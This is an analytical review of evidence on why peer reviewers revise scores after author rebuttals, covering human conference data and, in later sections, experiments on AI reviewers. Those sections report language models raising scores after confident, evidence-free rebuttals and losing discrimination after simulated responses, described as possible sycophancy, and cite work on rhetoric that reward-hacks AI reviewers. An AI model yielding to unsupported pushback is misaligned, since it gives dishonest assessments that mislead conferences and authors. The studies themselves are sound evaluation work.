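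*Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) gives a higher estimate for the same conference. It cites a 2022 version of Dershowitz and Verma's analysis for the claim that scores changed for 26.9% of papers and that the changes probably affected acceptance for 6.6%. In the magazine article, 51 accepted papers rose from a score at which acceptance had been uncertain, and 51 rejected papers had at least an even chance before their scores fell. Together these make up the same 6.6%, which may be where the figure came from. If so, the figure includes papers that were hurt by score changes as well as papers that were helped, and it doesn't separate the effect of author responses from other causes.

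For CHI 2020, 344 papers met the six conditions, and Dershowitz and Verma judged that 229 of them would probably have been accepted anyway. The other 115 are 3.7% of submissions. Their estimate for CHI 2021 is 3.6%. They also estimate that about 3% to 4% of the 59 submissions to one small conference in 2022 benefited, as did one or two of the 70 submissions to another.

These percentages look tiny partly because most submissions were never close to acceptance. CHI accepted 760 papers in 2020, and 115 papers is equal to 15% of that number. This is close to the share of places in ICLR's top 30% that went to different papers after author responses. Whether 15% of the programme justifies the effort is a matter of judgement. CHI's authors wrote almost 1.8 million words of responses that year, and its chairs openly wondered whether the responses were worth it. The conference has since replaced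 the response period with a revise-and-resubmit system.

Dershowitz and Verma also point out that acceptance is zero-sum, so when a good response gets one paper in, another loses its place. Responses therefore give a conference better papers only if the papers that moved up were stronger than the ones they displaced, and none of these counts measures that.

Authors seem to expect more from a response than it usually achieves. Liu and colleagues cite a survey of authors at a 2017 security conference that had no response period. About 30% of the less experienced authors and 20% of the experienced ones felt they could have persuaded their reviewers to accept the paper. Even the highest estimate for ACL is far below both figures.

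### Journals and other fields

Comparable counts are scarce outside computer science conferences. Counts for journals would also be hard to interpret, because journal reviewers usually judge a revised manuscript, so a more favourable second report may reflect a better paper rather than a change of mind about the old one. *Nature Communications* lets authors publish their reviews and responses alongside the paper, but this public record excludes the papers it rejected.

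Research on grant review offers the closest comparison. Liu and colleagues cite several studies of grant panels in which reviewers disagreed much less after discussing the proposals. They also cite an experiment in which 47% of reviewers updated their scores after seeing scores from fictitious other reviewers. These studies measured the influence of other reviewers, not of an applicant's answer, so the 47% is not directly comparable to the conference figures.

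Stelmakh and colleagues describe a study of medical care that gives a reason for caution about treating agreement between reviewers as a sign of accuracy. Pairs of reviewers judged the quality of care that patients had received and then discussed their judgements. Discussion brought the two members of a pair closer together but did not bring different pairs closer to each other. If the discussions had been leading people to the right answer, agreement between pairs should have improved as well.

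## Why human reviewers change their scores

People who want an AI reviewer to revise its scores as human reviewers do are assuming that human revisions mostly improve the scores. Acceptance decisions can't confirm this, because area chairs see the new scores before they decide.

In 2025 ICLR's area chairs seem to have relied on reviewers' scores more than usual. *Paper Copilot* groups papers with similar average scores and measures how mixed their outcomes were using the entropy H = −Σ p log p, where p is the share of a group with each outcome (rejection, poster, spotlight or oral presentation). H is zero if every paper in a group had the same outcome. Over the years H had grown roughly with the logarithm of the number of submissions, but in 2025 it fell below that trend despite a record 11,672 submissions. Decisions that follow average scores more closely are weaker evidence of whether a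 score deserved to rise.

Researchers have looked at what correlates with score changes, and the content of the author response mostly doesn't predict them well. If it did, that would be some evidence that reviewers weigh arguments.

### What predicts a score change

*Does My Rebuttal Matter?* treats this as a prediction task. For each review from ACL 2018, a model predicted whether the reviewer would raise, lower or keep the overall score. Some of its inputs came from the first round of scores: the reviewer's own score, the scores from the paper's other reviewers, the gaps between them, and each reviewer's stated confidence. The rest described the author response: its length, its similarity to the review, and how specific, polite and convincing its sentences were. Software trained on other kinds of text, such as news articles and web debates, rated those last three qualities.

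The model was a multinomial logistic regression. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results separately for each outcome, and converts the totals into probabilities:

P(outcome k) = exp(wₖ · x) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · x),

where x is the list of features and wₖ the list of weights for outcome k. A large positive weight for "raise" means that a feature goes with raised scores, given the values of the other features.

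Most reviewers keep their scores, so a model that always predicted "keep" would be right most of the time. The researchers therefore graded their model by macro-F1, which averages the scores for the three outcomes, counting both missed cases and false alarms for each. They tested the model on about 790 cases, and separately on about 590 from borderline papers.

| Information used | Macro-F1, all papers | Macro-F1, borderline papers |
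|---|---|---|
| None (always predict "keep") | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Author response only | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Scores only | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Scores and author response | 0.54 | 0.52 |

Adding the response to the scores improved the predictions by about 0.01 for all papers and 0.03 for borderline ones. Both gains were statistically significant but small. The most useful feature by far was the gap between the co-reviewers' average and the reviewer's own first score. Reviewers tended to move their scores toward that average. The response, especially how specific it was, helped the predictions more for borderline papers, so reviewers may read responses more carefully when the outcome depends on them. Only 31% of authors had agreed to share their responses, and they may not be typical.

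*What makes a successful rebuttal in computer science conferences?* found much the same at ICLR 2022, using a small neural network that predicted only whether a score would rise. Its performance was measured by AUC. Given two randomly chosen reviews, one whose score rose and one whose score didn't, AUC is the chance that the model ranks the first higher, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.770 with the reviewers' first scores, 0.714 with the authors' tactics, such as how much they wrote and whether they cited references, and 0.774 with all the features together. Tactics have some predictive value, but they add very little to the first scores.

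Kargaran and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, label the strategies in author responses for a sample of 4,000 papers from ICLR 2024 and 2025. They fitted the same kind of regression as the ACL study. The regression's macro-F1 was about 0.5, compared with 0.33 for guessing, and it was very poor at predicting falls in scores.

The table below gives some of its coefficients (the weights in the formula) and, for rises, their standard deviations over ten runs. Kargaran and colleagues put all the features on a common scale. The last column compares rises with unchanged scores by giving e^d, where d is the difference between their two coefficients. This is the factor by which the odds of a rise, relative to no change, are multiplied when the feature goes up by one unit.

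| Feature | Coefficient for a rise | Coefficient for no change | Factor for the odds of a rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's own first score | −1.01 ± 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Co-reviewers' average first score | 0.55 ± 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.7 |
| Number of posts by the reviewer | 0.20 ± 0.02 | −0.37 | 1.8 |
| Generic or vague defence | −0.29 ± 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Evidence-backed clarification | 0.23 ± 0.10 | −0.20 | 1.5 |
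| Bare agreement or disagreement | 0.19 ± 0.09 | −0.14 | 1.4 |
| Details of the method | −0.15 ± 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.75 |

Kargaran and colleagues rank features by the average size of their coefficients across all three outcomes. The reviewer's own first score ranks highest at 0.67, followed by the co-reviewers' average score at 0.37. The highest-ranked response strategy, vague defence, has 0.19. The first score's top rank is solid but partly trivial, because a reviewer who starts at 3 has more room to go up than one who starts at 8.

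It is less certain that co-reviewers' scores matter more than the response. They rank high partly because they also help to predict drops in score, which are rare. In the last column, a unit of vague defence lowers the odds of a rise by about as much as a unit of co-reviewer support increases them. Kong and colleagues also cite another analysis, which found that responses did change scores, but that the structure of the initial reviews limited how much.

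### What the authors wrote

The estimates for response strategies are much less precise than those for scores. The coefficients for vague defence and evidence-backed clarification are each only about twice their standard deviation. These deviations come from repeated runs on the same sample of papers, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

Oddly, bare agreement or disagreement has a positive coefficient, while details of the method, which should help, have a negative one. Overlapping labels may explain this, because bare agreement or disagreement is a subcategory of a broader strategy. If that strategy is vague defence, the same response has both labels in the model, and the positive coefficient may mean only that a bare answer does less harm than other vague ones. Authors may also agree in a few words when an objection is minor and the reviewer already likes the paper. The positive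 coefficient is therefore weak evidence that contradicting a reviewer without giving reasons works.

Reviewers who post more often are more likely both to raise their scores and to lower them. This is probably in part because changing a score leads reviewers to post more.

Differences between tactics were larger in the ICLR 2022 data. Scores rose in 36% of reviews whose responses were in the longest third and 9% of those whose responses were in the shortest third. The figures were 34% for the most polite third and 14% for the least polite. Scores rose 28% of the time when responses cited references and 19% when they didn't, and 29% of the time when responses mentioned another reviewer and 21% when they didn't.

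But these comparisons don't control for other factors. The politeness measure counts polite phrases, so longer responses will usually rate as more polite. Authors also have more reason to write at length when they think they have a chance. In the ACL regression, which controlled for other features, politeness made almost no difference to whether a borderline score rose, although scores fell more often after less polite responses.

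The ACL researchers also rated the responses to about 300 criticisms by hand. Strong responses cited specific lines of the paper, gave numbers, and often disagreed with the reviewer, explaining why a request was hard to meet or outside the scope of the work. Weak responses were mostly polite and conceded the point, then vaguely promised to address it later.

Human readers can evidently recognise a good response, but the software's ratings are a crude substitute for their judgment. When the researchers asked people which of two sentences was more convincing, they agreed with one another only 64% of the time. A noisy measure usually gets a small coefficient even if the quality it measures matters a lot, whereas reviewers' scores enter the model without error. This makes responses look less influential than they are. None of these studies recorded whether the authors were right, which would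 be the most useful thing to know.

### Changes to the overall score alone

In 72% of the ICLR 2025 reviews whose overall score rose, the other scores (soundness, presentation, contribution and the reviewer's confidence) all stayed the same. (Kargaran and colleagues give 71%, which includes reviews whose overall score fell.) Only 12% of the reviewers who raised the overall score also changed the soundness score.

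A reviewer who learns that a supposed flaw in an experiment isn't there has a reason to raise the soundness score. Few did, which could mean that reviewers who raised their overall scores were going along with their colleagues or rewarding the authors' effort. But busy reviewers may update only the overall score because it's the one everybody looks at. Soundness also has only four levels, and fixing one experiment may not justify raising the score by a whole level.

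### Conformity and its rivals

*Does My Rebuttal Matter?* concludes that conformity bias, the desire to agree with a group, plays a prominent part in peer review. Reviewers' scores do converge. At ICLR, the average difference between two reviewers' scores for the same paper shrank by 10% during the 2024 review process and by 9% during the 2025 one (from about 1.46 points to 1.33). At ICLR 2022, the average share of a paper's reviewer pairs whose scores were both positive or both negative rose from 62% to 69%. ACL 2018 had a very similar increase.

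In 2025, reviewer disagreement fell by 48% for papers that ICLR chose for oral presentation but by only 6% for rejected papers. Kargaran and colleagues take this to mean that co-reviewers have more influence on strong papers. Selection could also produce much of this pattern, because ICLR is less likely to choose a paper whose reviewers still disagree after the response period.

Scores can also converge without any reviewer looking at another's. Suppose each first score is the paper's true value plus the reviewer's own error, sᵢ = T + eᵢ, and that the errors are independent and have the same variance. Suppose also that the author response corrects every error, so that all reviewers end up at T. Reviewer i's score then changes by −eᵢ. The gap between the co-reviewers' average and reviewer i's first score is ē − eᵢ, where ē is the co-reviewers' average error. For a paper with n reviewers, the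 correlation between the change and the gap is

√((n − 1)/n),

which is 0.87 for four reviewers. Nobody in this imaginary conference conforms, and every change is a correct reaction to the authors. Yet the gap between a reviewer and the co-reviewers is an excellent predictor of change, because the co-reviewers' scores are a good estimate of the paper's merit. The central result of the ACL regression is therefore compatible with reviewers who are entirely rational.

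Real responses are less effective than that, but a weaker version of the same thing happens when people merely reconsider. An unusually low score is more likely than others to be too low, so a second look tends to raise it. This is called regression to the mean. The ACL scores fit this pattern. Scores that reviewers raised had started at 2.65 on average and scores they lowered at 4.17, compared with an average of 3.17 for all first scores. Regression to the mean might also explain why reviewers who raised their scores had submitted their reviews about 20 hours earlier, on average, than those who lowered them, since early reviewers gave slightly lower first scores.

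Reviewers also learn from one another. If one notices that a proof fails, or that a supposedly missing experiment is in the appendix, the others have a good reason to change their scores. One answer from the authors may also settle an objection that several reviewers shared.

Area chairs also often encourage reviewers to agree. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist who worked on both the herding and the anchoring trials discussed below, criticised the ACL study's use of "peer pressure" and its treatment of correlation and causation. Gao, Eger and colleagues replied in *Additional Notes* that they had meant any incentive to update scores and reach a consensus. They acknowledged that area chairs often encourage this explicitly, for example by insisting on a discussion only when scores differ widely.

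Gao and colleagues also said that they had not separated the influence of co-reviewers' arguments from that of their scores. This weakens the original conclusion considerably, since changing one's mind because of a co-reviewer's good argument is not a bias. They suggested separating the two influences with an experiment in which some reviewers see only the scores and others only the comments.

Kargaran and colleagues found that many score changes, mostly increases, happened within an hour of ICLR releasing the reviews, when few authors could have written a response. If the timing is right, the reviewers most likely changed their scores after reading the other reviews. However, the website initially stamps every review with the release time, so some of these early changes may be an artefact.

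### Randomised trials

Experiments can separate some of these explanations. The clearest sign of social influence comes from the grant-review experiment, in which many reviewers changed their scores in response to invented scores from fictitious colleagues. The invented scores contained no information about the applications, but the reviewers didn't know that and may have reasonably treated them as evidence.

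Stelmakh and colleagues tested a narrower kind of influence at ICML 2020, namely whether the first person to speak in the reviewers' discussion sways the result. They randomly split papers into two groups. For one group, they asked the most positive reviewer to open the discussion and then asked the most negative one to contribute. For the other, they reversed the order. They asked both reviewers in each case so that the groups would differ in who spoke first but not in who took part. If reviewers follow the first opinion they hear, ICML should have accepted more of the papers where the positive reviewer went first.

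According to Liu and colleagues, the trial found no evidence that reviewers conform to whoever speaks first in a discussion. Reviewers had already written their own reviews before the discussion, which may have protected them. They may still conform in other ways, because a group can drift towards its majority no matter who speaks first.

Liu and colleagues tested whether reviewers anchor, or stay too close to their first scores when they learn something new. They recruited 108 researchers, mostly PhD students, from nine American universities and asked each to review the same invented paper about a tool that flags untrustworthy products on shopping websites.

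The paper's main result was an animated chart. The 54 reviewers in the control group saw it working. The other 54 saw it stuck on the first frame, where the tool had improved a rating only from 2.21 to 2.23. The full animation ended at 2.63. After these reviewers submitted their reviews, the experimenter pretended to discover a technical fault, asked them to reload the page, and invited them to revise any part of their reviews. Since the authors had not caused the fault, reviewers had no reason to mark them down for it.

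Reviewers who don't anchor should end up with the same scores as people who saw the working chart from the start.

| Score | Broken chart, first review | Broken chart, after revision | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1–10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| Evaluation (1–4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

The revised scores did not differ significantly from the control group's, so Liu and colleagues found no evidence of anchoring. But the overall scores do little to rule it out. The researchers had planned to detect a difference of 0.25 points, but the scores varied more than they expected. With 54 people per group and the reported variances, a standard calculation suggests that the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 points. The working chart had added only about 0.5 points, so even if no reviewer had changed their score, the trial would have had little better than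 an even chance of detecting the anchoring. The evaluation score, which rates how well the evidence supports the conclusions, is more informative, because the broken chart clearly lowered it and the whole difference disappeared when reviewers revised their scores.

The trial also shows that a low rate of score changes doesn't prove that reviewers are stubborn. Only 15 of the 54 reviewers changed their overall score after seeing a much better result, a rate close to ICLR's, yet on average they closed about three quarters of the gap.

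Fourteen of those 15 also changed at least one category score, such as evaluation or soundness, whereas only 28% of the ICLR reviewers who raised their overall score changed any other score. This makes it somewhat less likely that most score increases at ICLR come from corrected facts. The comparison is loose, because ICLR's reviewers each had several papers to review and no experimenter waiting for them to finish. The trial also had no co-reviewers and no authors to argue with, so it tested only whether people can take in a correction when there is no dispute.

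In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) report a far larger trial at ICLR 2025. They randomly selected about half of 44,831 reviews to receive private feedback from a system of language models before the discussion with authors began. The system mostly asked reviewers to make vague criticisms more specific, but it could also point them to passages that might answer their questions or flag unprofessional remarks. Reviewers were free to ignore the feedback, but 27% of those who received it updated their reviews, compared with 9% of the control group.

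In the discussion that followed, authors wrote an average of 855 words in response to reviews selected for feedback and 807 in response to the others. Reviewers' replies were also about 5% longer for the selected reviews. During the discussion, 31.7% of the reviewers who had received feedback edited at least one score, compared with 30.6% of those who had not. ICLR accepted 32.3% of the papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% of those with none, but this difference was not statistically significant.

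If every review were independent, the 1.1-percentage-point difference in score edits would be about two and a half standard errors, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. Reviews of the same paper are not independent, so the evidence is weaker. The effect on reviewers who rewrote their reviews because of the feedback may be larger than 1.1 points, because most reviewers did not change theirs. If the whole difference came from the extra 17 in every 100 who rewrote because of the feedback, rewriting made them about six percentage points more likely to edit a score later.

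We would expect this if clear objections get better answers and reviewers react to those answers. But being prompted by the system to reread a paper may by itself have made reviewers more willing to change their scores. The figure also counts changes to any score, up or down. Thakkar and colleagues didn't measure whether the changed scores were more accurate.

### The reset at ICLR 2026

The next year, ICLR discarded every score change. On 27 November 2025 it learned that a bug in OpenReview, the website that hosts its reviews, had exposed the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. Someone had collected the details of more than 10,000 papers, 45% of the conference's total. ICLR heard of possible collusion between authors and reviewers, and found that outsiders had harassed reviewers and offered them bribes.

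People might have been exploiting the bug since 11 November, around the start of the discussion, so the organisers could not trust any change made since then. They froze the discussion, restored the reviews and scores to their original state, and gave each paper a new area chair.

The new chairs read the original reviews, the author responses and the comments reviewers had already posted. ICLR explains in its retrospective that the chairs had to infer how each case would have turned out if the discussion had gone ahead as normal. The organisers found that reviewers' opinions were related to acceptance much as in earlier years, and took this as a sign that the approach had worked.

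ICLR's experience suggests that a conference can manage without revised scores, because an area chair can read a response and judge whether it deals with an objection. It is much weaker evidence about whether the missing score changes would have been good ones. ICLR treated all papers the same way, so there was no comparison group. Reviewers had about two weeks to write that a response had satisfied them, and the new chairs could read those comments. The overall trend could also look similar even if many decisions on individual papers were different.

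Chairs were also instructed to predict the normal outcome, so if reviewers normally raise their scores out of conformity, a chair who predicted well would have reproduced the effects of that conformity. *Paper Copilot* was collecting data on the 2026 reviews. If it saved the discarded scores, someone could at least check how often the chairs' decisions agreed with them.

### How to test whether changes track merit

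Testing whether human score changes track merit requires a measure of merit that doesn't come from the reviewers who changed their scores. A conference could give several hundred papers to a new panel that reads each paper together with the author response and doesn't see anyone else's scores. This would reproduce Liu and colleagues' control group with real papers. If score changes track merit, a paper's average score after the response period should predict the panel's score better than its average before.

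The test has to use average scores. When reviewers all move towards the middle, each score usually becomes a better guide to the paper because it now reflects several people's judgement, but the average stays the same and the conference has learned nothing new about the paper.

*Does My Rebuttal Matter?* proposes hiding reviewers from one another and letting only the area chair see all the reviews. A conference that did this for a random half of its papers could measure how much co-reviewers contribute to the convergence of scores. If scores converged just as much in the hidden half, conformity would be at most a minor cause. If they converged much less, the conference could show some reviewers only scores and others only comments, as Gao and colleagues propose, to test whether the arguments or the numbers were responsible.

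A fresh panel might still be persuaded by a wrong response, so experimenters would need to know which objections are sound. They could run a mock conference, let reviewers raise their own objections, and have independent experts check each one. Some reviewers with unsound objections would then receive a response containing evidence against those objections. Others, with either sound or unsound objections, would receive a response without evidence, and a control group could rescore the paper without receiving a response.

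Reviewers who respond to merit should often raise their scores when the evidence shows they were wrong, but hardly more often than the control group when a response is confident and gives them no reason to. An experiment would need about 290 reviews per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 30% and 20% of reviewers raising their scores. Reviewers would also need to say which objections they had dropped.

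## Whether AI reviewers give way more easily than human reviewers

No published experiment appears to have tested whether human reviewers change their scores after reading confident responses that contain no evidence. Wang and colleagues have run such an experiment on models. They took 100 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, 25 each from the orals, spotlights, posters and rejections, and removed anything that could identify the authors. Two models, Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.1, reviewed each paper and scored it from 0 to 10. A program then wrote a confident response without evidence to each model's criticisms, and the model scored the paper again.

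### What confident contradiction did to scores

Gemini 2.5 raised its scores by an average of 0.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.48) and GPT 5.1 by 0.65 (0.58 to 0.71), or about 0.53 across both models. No score fell. Wang and colleagues write that 81% of papers received a higher score, but in the caption to their chart of the same results they give the figure as 89% of cases. They don't explain the difference.

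Most of these rises were small. If 81% of papers rose and the overall average was 0.53, the papers that rose gained about 0.65 points on average. The confidence intervals also imply that scores moved by fractions of a point. If Gemini had raised 42 papers by one whole point and left the other 58 unchanged, its interval would have been about 50% wider. So either the models scored in decimals or the researchers averaged several runs. Either way, a gain of a few tenths counts as a rise.

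A confident tone alone doesn't seem to raise these models' scores. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues rewrote the papers' main claims more boldly, and the scores fell slightly, by 0.10 with Gemini and 0.24 with GPT. An author response differs from a bolder paper because it contradicts something the model has just written and leads to a second score. The experiment doesn't separate these two differences, and scoring the paper again could change the score even if the response had no influence.

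Wang and colleagues call the result a near-universal capitulation, but they didn't check whether the criticisms were sound, and some were probably wrong. Still, authors can contradict a correct review as confidently as a wrong one, so a bare contradiction gives a reviewer very little reason to change a score. Scores also rose about as much for papers accepted for oral presentation as for rejected papers. A model that was rechecking its criticisms would probably have withdrawn more of them on the best papers.

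In *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers rescored rejected papers that had actually been revised, based on the first AI reviews. The average score rose from 5.66 to 6.02 for 35 human-written papers and from 5.79 to 6.09 for 22 model-written ones. These gains of 0.36 and 0.30 are smaller than the ones Wang and colleagues got from empty responses, and regression to the mean probably inflates them, since only papers with low first scores were revised. The two experiments used different set-ups, so the exact gap means little. Still, it's a bad sign if contradicting an AI reviewer raises scores about as much as fixing the paper.

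### Whether the second judgement was better

A higher score after an author's response would be good if it made the model's judgment more accurate. Sahu and colleagues provide some evidence from ReviewerToo, their simulated review process, in which a model also plays the author. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to recommend acceptance or rejection for 1,963 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, and compared its recommendations with the conference's decisions. The model played several kinds of reviewer, including a theorist, an empiricist focused on experiments, and a "pedagogical" reviewer focused on clarity.

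With the author response, the theorist's macro-F1 for accept-or-reject recommendations fell from 71.9 to 63.6 on a scale of 0 to 100, and the pedagogical reviewer's fell from 68.2 to 63.0. The empiricist's fell to 60.4, but Sahu and colleagues give two different starting figures, 70.7 and 65.3. The second fits their other results. If it is correct, the three reviewers lost about 5 to 8 points each.

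The paper labels the columns used for the table below as false positive and false negative rates, but the numbers agree with its main results only if they are the share of accepted papers that the model accepted and the share of rejected papers that it rejected. The table converts the second to the share of rejected papers that the model wrongly accepted.

| AI reviewer | Accepted papers it accepted | Rejected papers it accepted | d′ |
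|---|---|---|---|
| Theorist | 76.0% → 88.0% | 31.6% → 55.5% | 1.2 → 1.0 |
| Pedagogical | 48.7% → 76.3% | 11.2% → 50.2% | 1.2 → 0.7 |
| Empiricist | 45.4% → 73.5% | 12.9% → 51.5% | 1.0 → 0.6 |

All three reviewers became much more generous after the author response. Some of that change was justified for the pedagogical reviewer and the empiricist, which had each accepted about 28% of the papers in this sample before the response, while ICLR had accepted 45%. After the response, they each accepted about 62%.

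The last column separates generosity from the ability to tell good papers from bad ones. It uses a standard measure from signal detection theory,

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of accepted papers that the AI reviewer accepted, F is the share of rejected papers that it accepted, and z converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. A reviewer that can't tell the two groups apart has a d′ of 0, however strict or lenient it is. If the response had only made the AI reviewers more lenient, d′ would have stayed about the same. It fell for all three, so they also became worse at distinguishing the papers ICLR accepted from those it rejected.

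Sahu and colleagues suggest sycophancy as a possible reason. But their simulated responses cited evidence and could offer concrete revisions, such as releasing code or adding an experiment. The AI reviewers may have given credit for promises that nobody would keep. ICLR's decisions are also an imperfect measure of merit, and the human reviewers behind them had read the real authors' responses, not the simulated ones. Like the experiment by Wang and colleagues, this one had no group of papers that the model judged a second time without reading a response.

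### The comparison with people

An average rise of half a point sounds like a weakness peculiar to machines until one works out the same figure for people. In the data from Kargaran and colleagues, scores rose in about 10,261 of the 33,861 ICLR 2025 reviews that authors answered and fell in about 536. If these changes were of average size for the year (1.70 points for a rise and 1.85 for a fall), the mean change was

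(10,261 × 1.70 − 536 × 1.85) / 33,861 ≈ 0.49.

| Reviewer and situation | Rose | Fell | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, after a response (ICLR 2025) | 30% | 2% | +0.49 |
| People, without a response (ICLR 2025) | 4% | 1% | +0.05 |
| Models, after an evidence-free response | 81% of papers | 0% | +0.53 |

Scores changed by a similar amount on average after an author response, whether the reviewers were people or models, but the models made small changes often and people made large changes rarely. The human mean for ICLR 2024, calculated the same way, is 0.35.

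Much of the difference in how often scores change could come from the gaps in ICLR's scale of 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10. Suppose every reviewer's private opinion of a paper rose by 0.53 after the response, that these opinions were evenly spread between 3 and 8, and that reviewers always reported the nearest permitted score. A reported score would then rise only if the opinion crossed 4, 5.5 or 7. With three such thresholds in a five-point range, about 0.53 × 3/5 = 32% of scores would rise, by an average of 5/3 ≈ 1.7 points, which almost exactly matches the human figures.

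This doesn't prove that human reviewers' opinions rise slightly after every response. Lu found that 70% of scores didn't change at EMNLP 2025, where reviewers could move in half-points. But that scale runs only from 1 to 5, so a half-point is an eighth of the range, more than twice the models' typical change. Nobody seems to have asked human reviewers to score on a scale fine enough to detect changes as small as those Wang and colleagues measured. The 81% and the 30% therefore can't be compared as rates of giving way, and it is safer to compare the means.

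Authors at ICLR could correct misreadings, run new experiments and upload a better paper, and human reviewers' scores then moved by about half a point on average. The models' scores moved as far after empty responses. The nearest thing to an empty response in the human data is a short one. At ICLR 2022, scores rose in 9% of the reviews whose responses were in the shortest third. At 1.7 points per rise, the mean gain would be about 0.15, well below the models' 0.53. But a short response can still contain a decisive correction, and authors probably write less when they think a paper will be rejected, so this is only weak evidence that human reviewers raise scores less when a response offers less.

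Human reviewers could also see their co-reviewers' scores. This probably explains more of the changes in individual scores than of the average rise, since scores at ICML 2020 converged while the average hardly changed. If co-reviewers pushed ICLR's scores up, author responses account for less of the 0.49 rise, and the models look worse by comparison.

Other differences favour the models. A model always processes the authors' response, but about half of ICLR's reviewers never posted in the discussion, and some of them may not have read the response. When reviewers did post, the mean change in score was about 0.64 points. That figure probably overstates the effect of responses, but on this evidence people who engage with a response aren't obviously firmer than these two models.

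The mix of papers also affects the comparison. ICLR had accepted three quarters of the papers in the experiment, compared with about a third of all submissions. Human scores rose mostly on papers that were later accepted, partly because higher scores help papers get accepted. If papers whose average score rose gained the same 0.76 points whether or not they were accepted, accepted papers gained about 0.67 points on average and the rest about 0.23. A sample in which three quarters of the papers were accepted would then have gained about 0.56 points on average.

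The human average lies between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on how one counts, and the models' average falls inside that range. The models moved about as far as people do, but without being given a reason. Evidence is missing on whether people would do the same.

### Predicting how people will react

A model might also concede too readily because it misjudges how reviewers normally behave. Wei and colleagues tested something close to this by giving OpenAI's o3 a paper from ICLR 2025, one human review with its score, and the authors' response, and asking it to predict the reviewer's final score. The prompt included zero to three worked examples.

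On average, o3's predictions missed the final score by 0.67 to 0.76 points. When it had to predict the change in the score, it missed by 0.73 to 0.94 points, and more examples didn't help. Always predicting "no change" would miss by the average size of the human changes, which was about 0.42 points across all ICLR 2025 reviews and 0.54 across those that authors answered. The samples differ, but o3 apparently did worse after seeing the whole exchange than it would have done by assuming that reviewers never change their scores.

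A model can only do worse than that forecast by predicting changes that don't happen, or by getting the direction or size of real changes badly wrong. Wei and colleagues don't report the direction of the errors, so the result can't show that o3 predicted too many rises. The instructions may also have contributed to the errors, because they described a 6 as "weak reject", whereas at ICLR a 6 was marginally above the acceptance threshold. In addition, the task was to predict whether someone else would be persuaded, which doesn't test whether o3 would be persuaded itself.

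Wei and colleagues blame the public records, which show that a score changed but not why. Lu identifies another problem, which is that some datasets keep only the score given after the authors' response and pair it with the text of the original review. When Lu tested models that predict a score from a review's text, using the later scores made the models look more accurate and changed which one ranked first. An AI reviewer trained on such records may learn to give a post-response score before the authors have responded.

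### How much of the rise is noise

Models don't always give a paper the same score twice. Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland had models write nearly 14,000 reviews of 200 papers from ICLR 2025 and 2026, with each model reviewing each paper ten times under identical conditions. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports that the most consistent model, GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score in all ten reviews for 56.5% of papers. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did so for a percentage in the low thirties. Depending on the model, the ten scores stayed within one point of each other for 91.5% to 100% of papers.

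Requiring ten identical scores is a strict test, because a response triggers only one new score. If each of the other 43.5% of papers received two neighbouring scores, two randomly chosen runs would differ 20% of the time when the ten runs split nine to one, and 56% of the time when they split five to five. Across all 200 papers, a single rerun of GPT-6 Sol would therefore change the score in roughly 9% to 24% of cases, and about half of those changes would be downward.

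Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, found a similar amount of noise in other recent models. Guo had twenty models review papers submitted to ICLR 2027 on the conference's new four-level scale, and ran four of the models twice on a sample of up to 24 papers. From the first run to the second, the verdict changed between rejection and acceptance on one paper for Claude Opus 4.6, one for Claude Opus 5.5, three for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and five for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Of the changes with the two Gemini models, three were to acceptance and five were to rejection.

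Random noise of this kind can't explain why scores rose for 81% of papers and fell for none. It also has little effect on averages. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) measured how writing style affects scores from GPT-5 mini, once with one review per paper and once with the mean of three. The two sets of estimates differed by 0.04 points on average and never by more than 0.1, far less than the rises of 0.42 and 0.65.

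After reading a response, the models probably adjust their first score rather than score the paper afresh. *Style over Substance?* (2026) had each of its models review ten papers ten times each. The standard deviation of repeated scores for the same paper was about 0.5 points for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the difference between two independent scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.7. The confidence intervals in the experiment by Wang and colleagues imply that the change from first score to second had a standard deviation of only about 0.33. Unless Wang and colleagues averaged several runs, the models stayed close to their first scores and raised them slightly, which is more like a habit of making small concessions than a reconsideration of the paper.

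### What a second look does without a challenge

Wang and colleagues compared the model's scores before and after the response. Noise that raises and lowers scores equally is easy to rule out as the cause of a change, but scores may also drift in one direction simply because the model is asked to score again. Only a matched control can measure that drift, and they describe none. A neutral follow-up, in which the model rereads its review and scores the paper again without seeing a response, would have taken little extra work.

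Guo's experiments suggest what this control might find. Guo removed the scores and any hint of a verdict from the models' reviews, then asked each model, in a new session, to rate the paper based on its own criticisms. No author had challenged those criticisms. The table shows the share of papers each model rated on the accept side.

| Model | Original review | Rating its own criticisms | Rating them with the paper in view |
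|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 36% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14% | 7% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79% | 56% | – |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 8% | 6% | – |
| GPT-6 Sol | 29% | 8% | 38% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4% | 4% | 4% |

Most verdicts became harsher or stayed the same. If unchallenged models tend to drift downwards, the true effect of the response in the experiment by Wang and colleagues was larger than 0.53, because it also offset that drift. GPT-6 Sol is an exception, as it became more generous when it could also see the paper. These results make an upward drift less likely but don't exclude it, because they come from new sessions on 22 to 24 papers, not second turns in a conversation.

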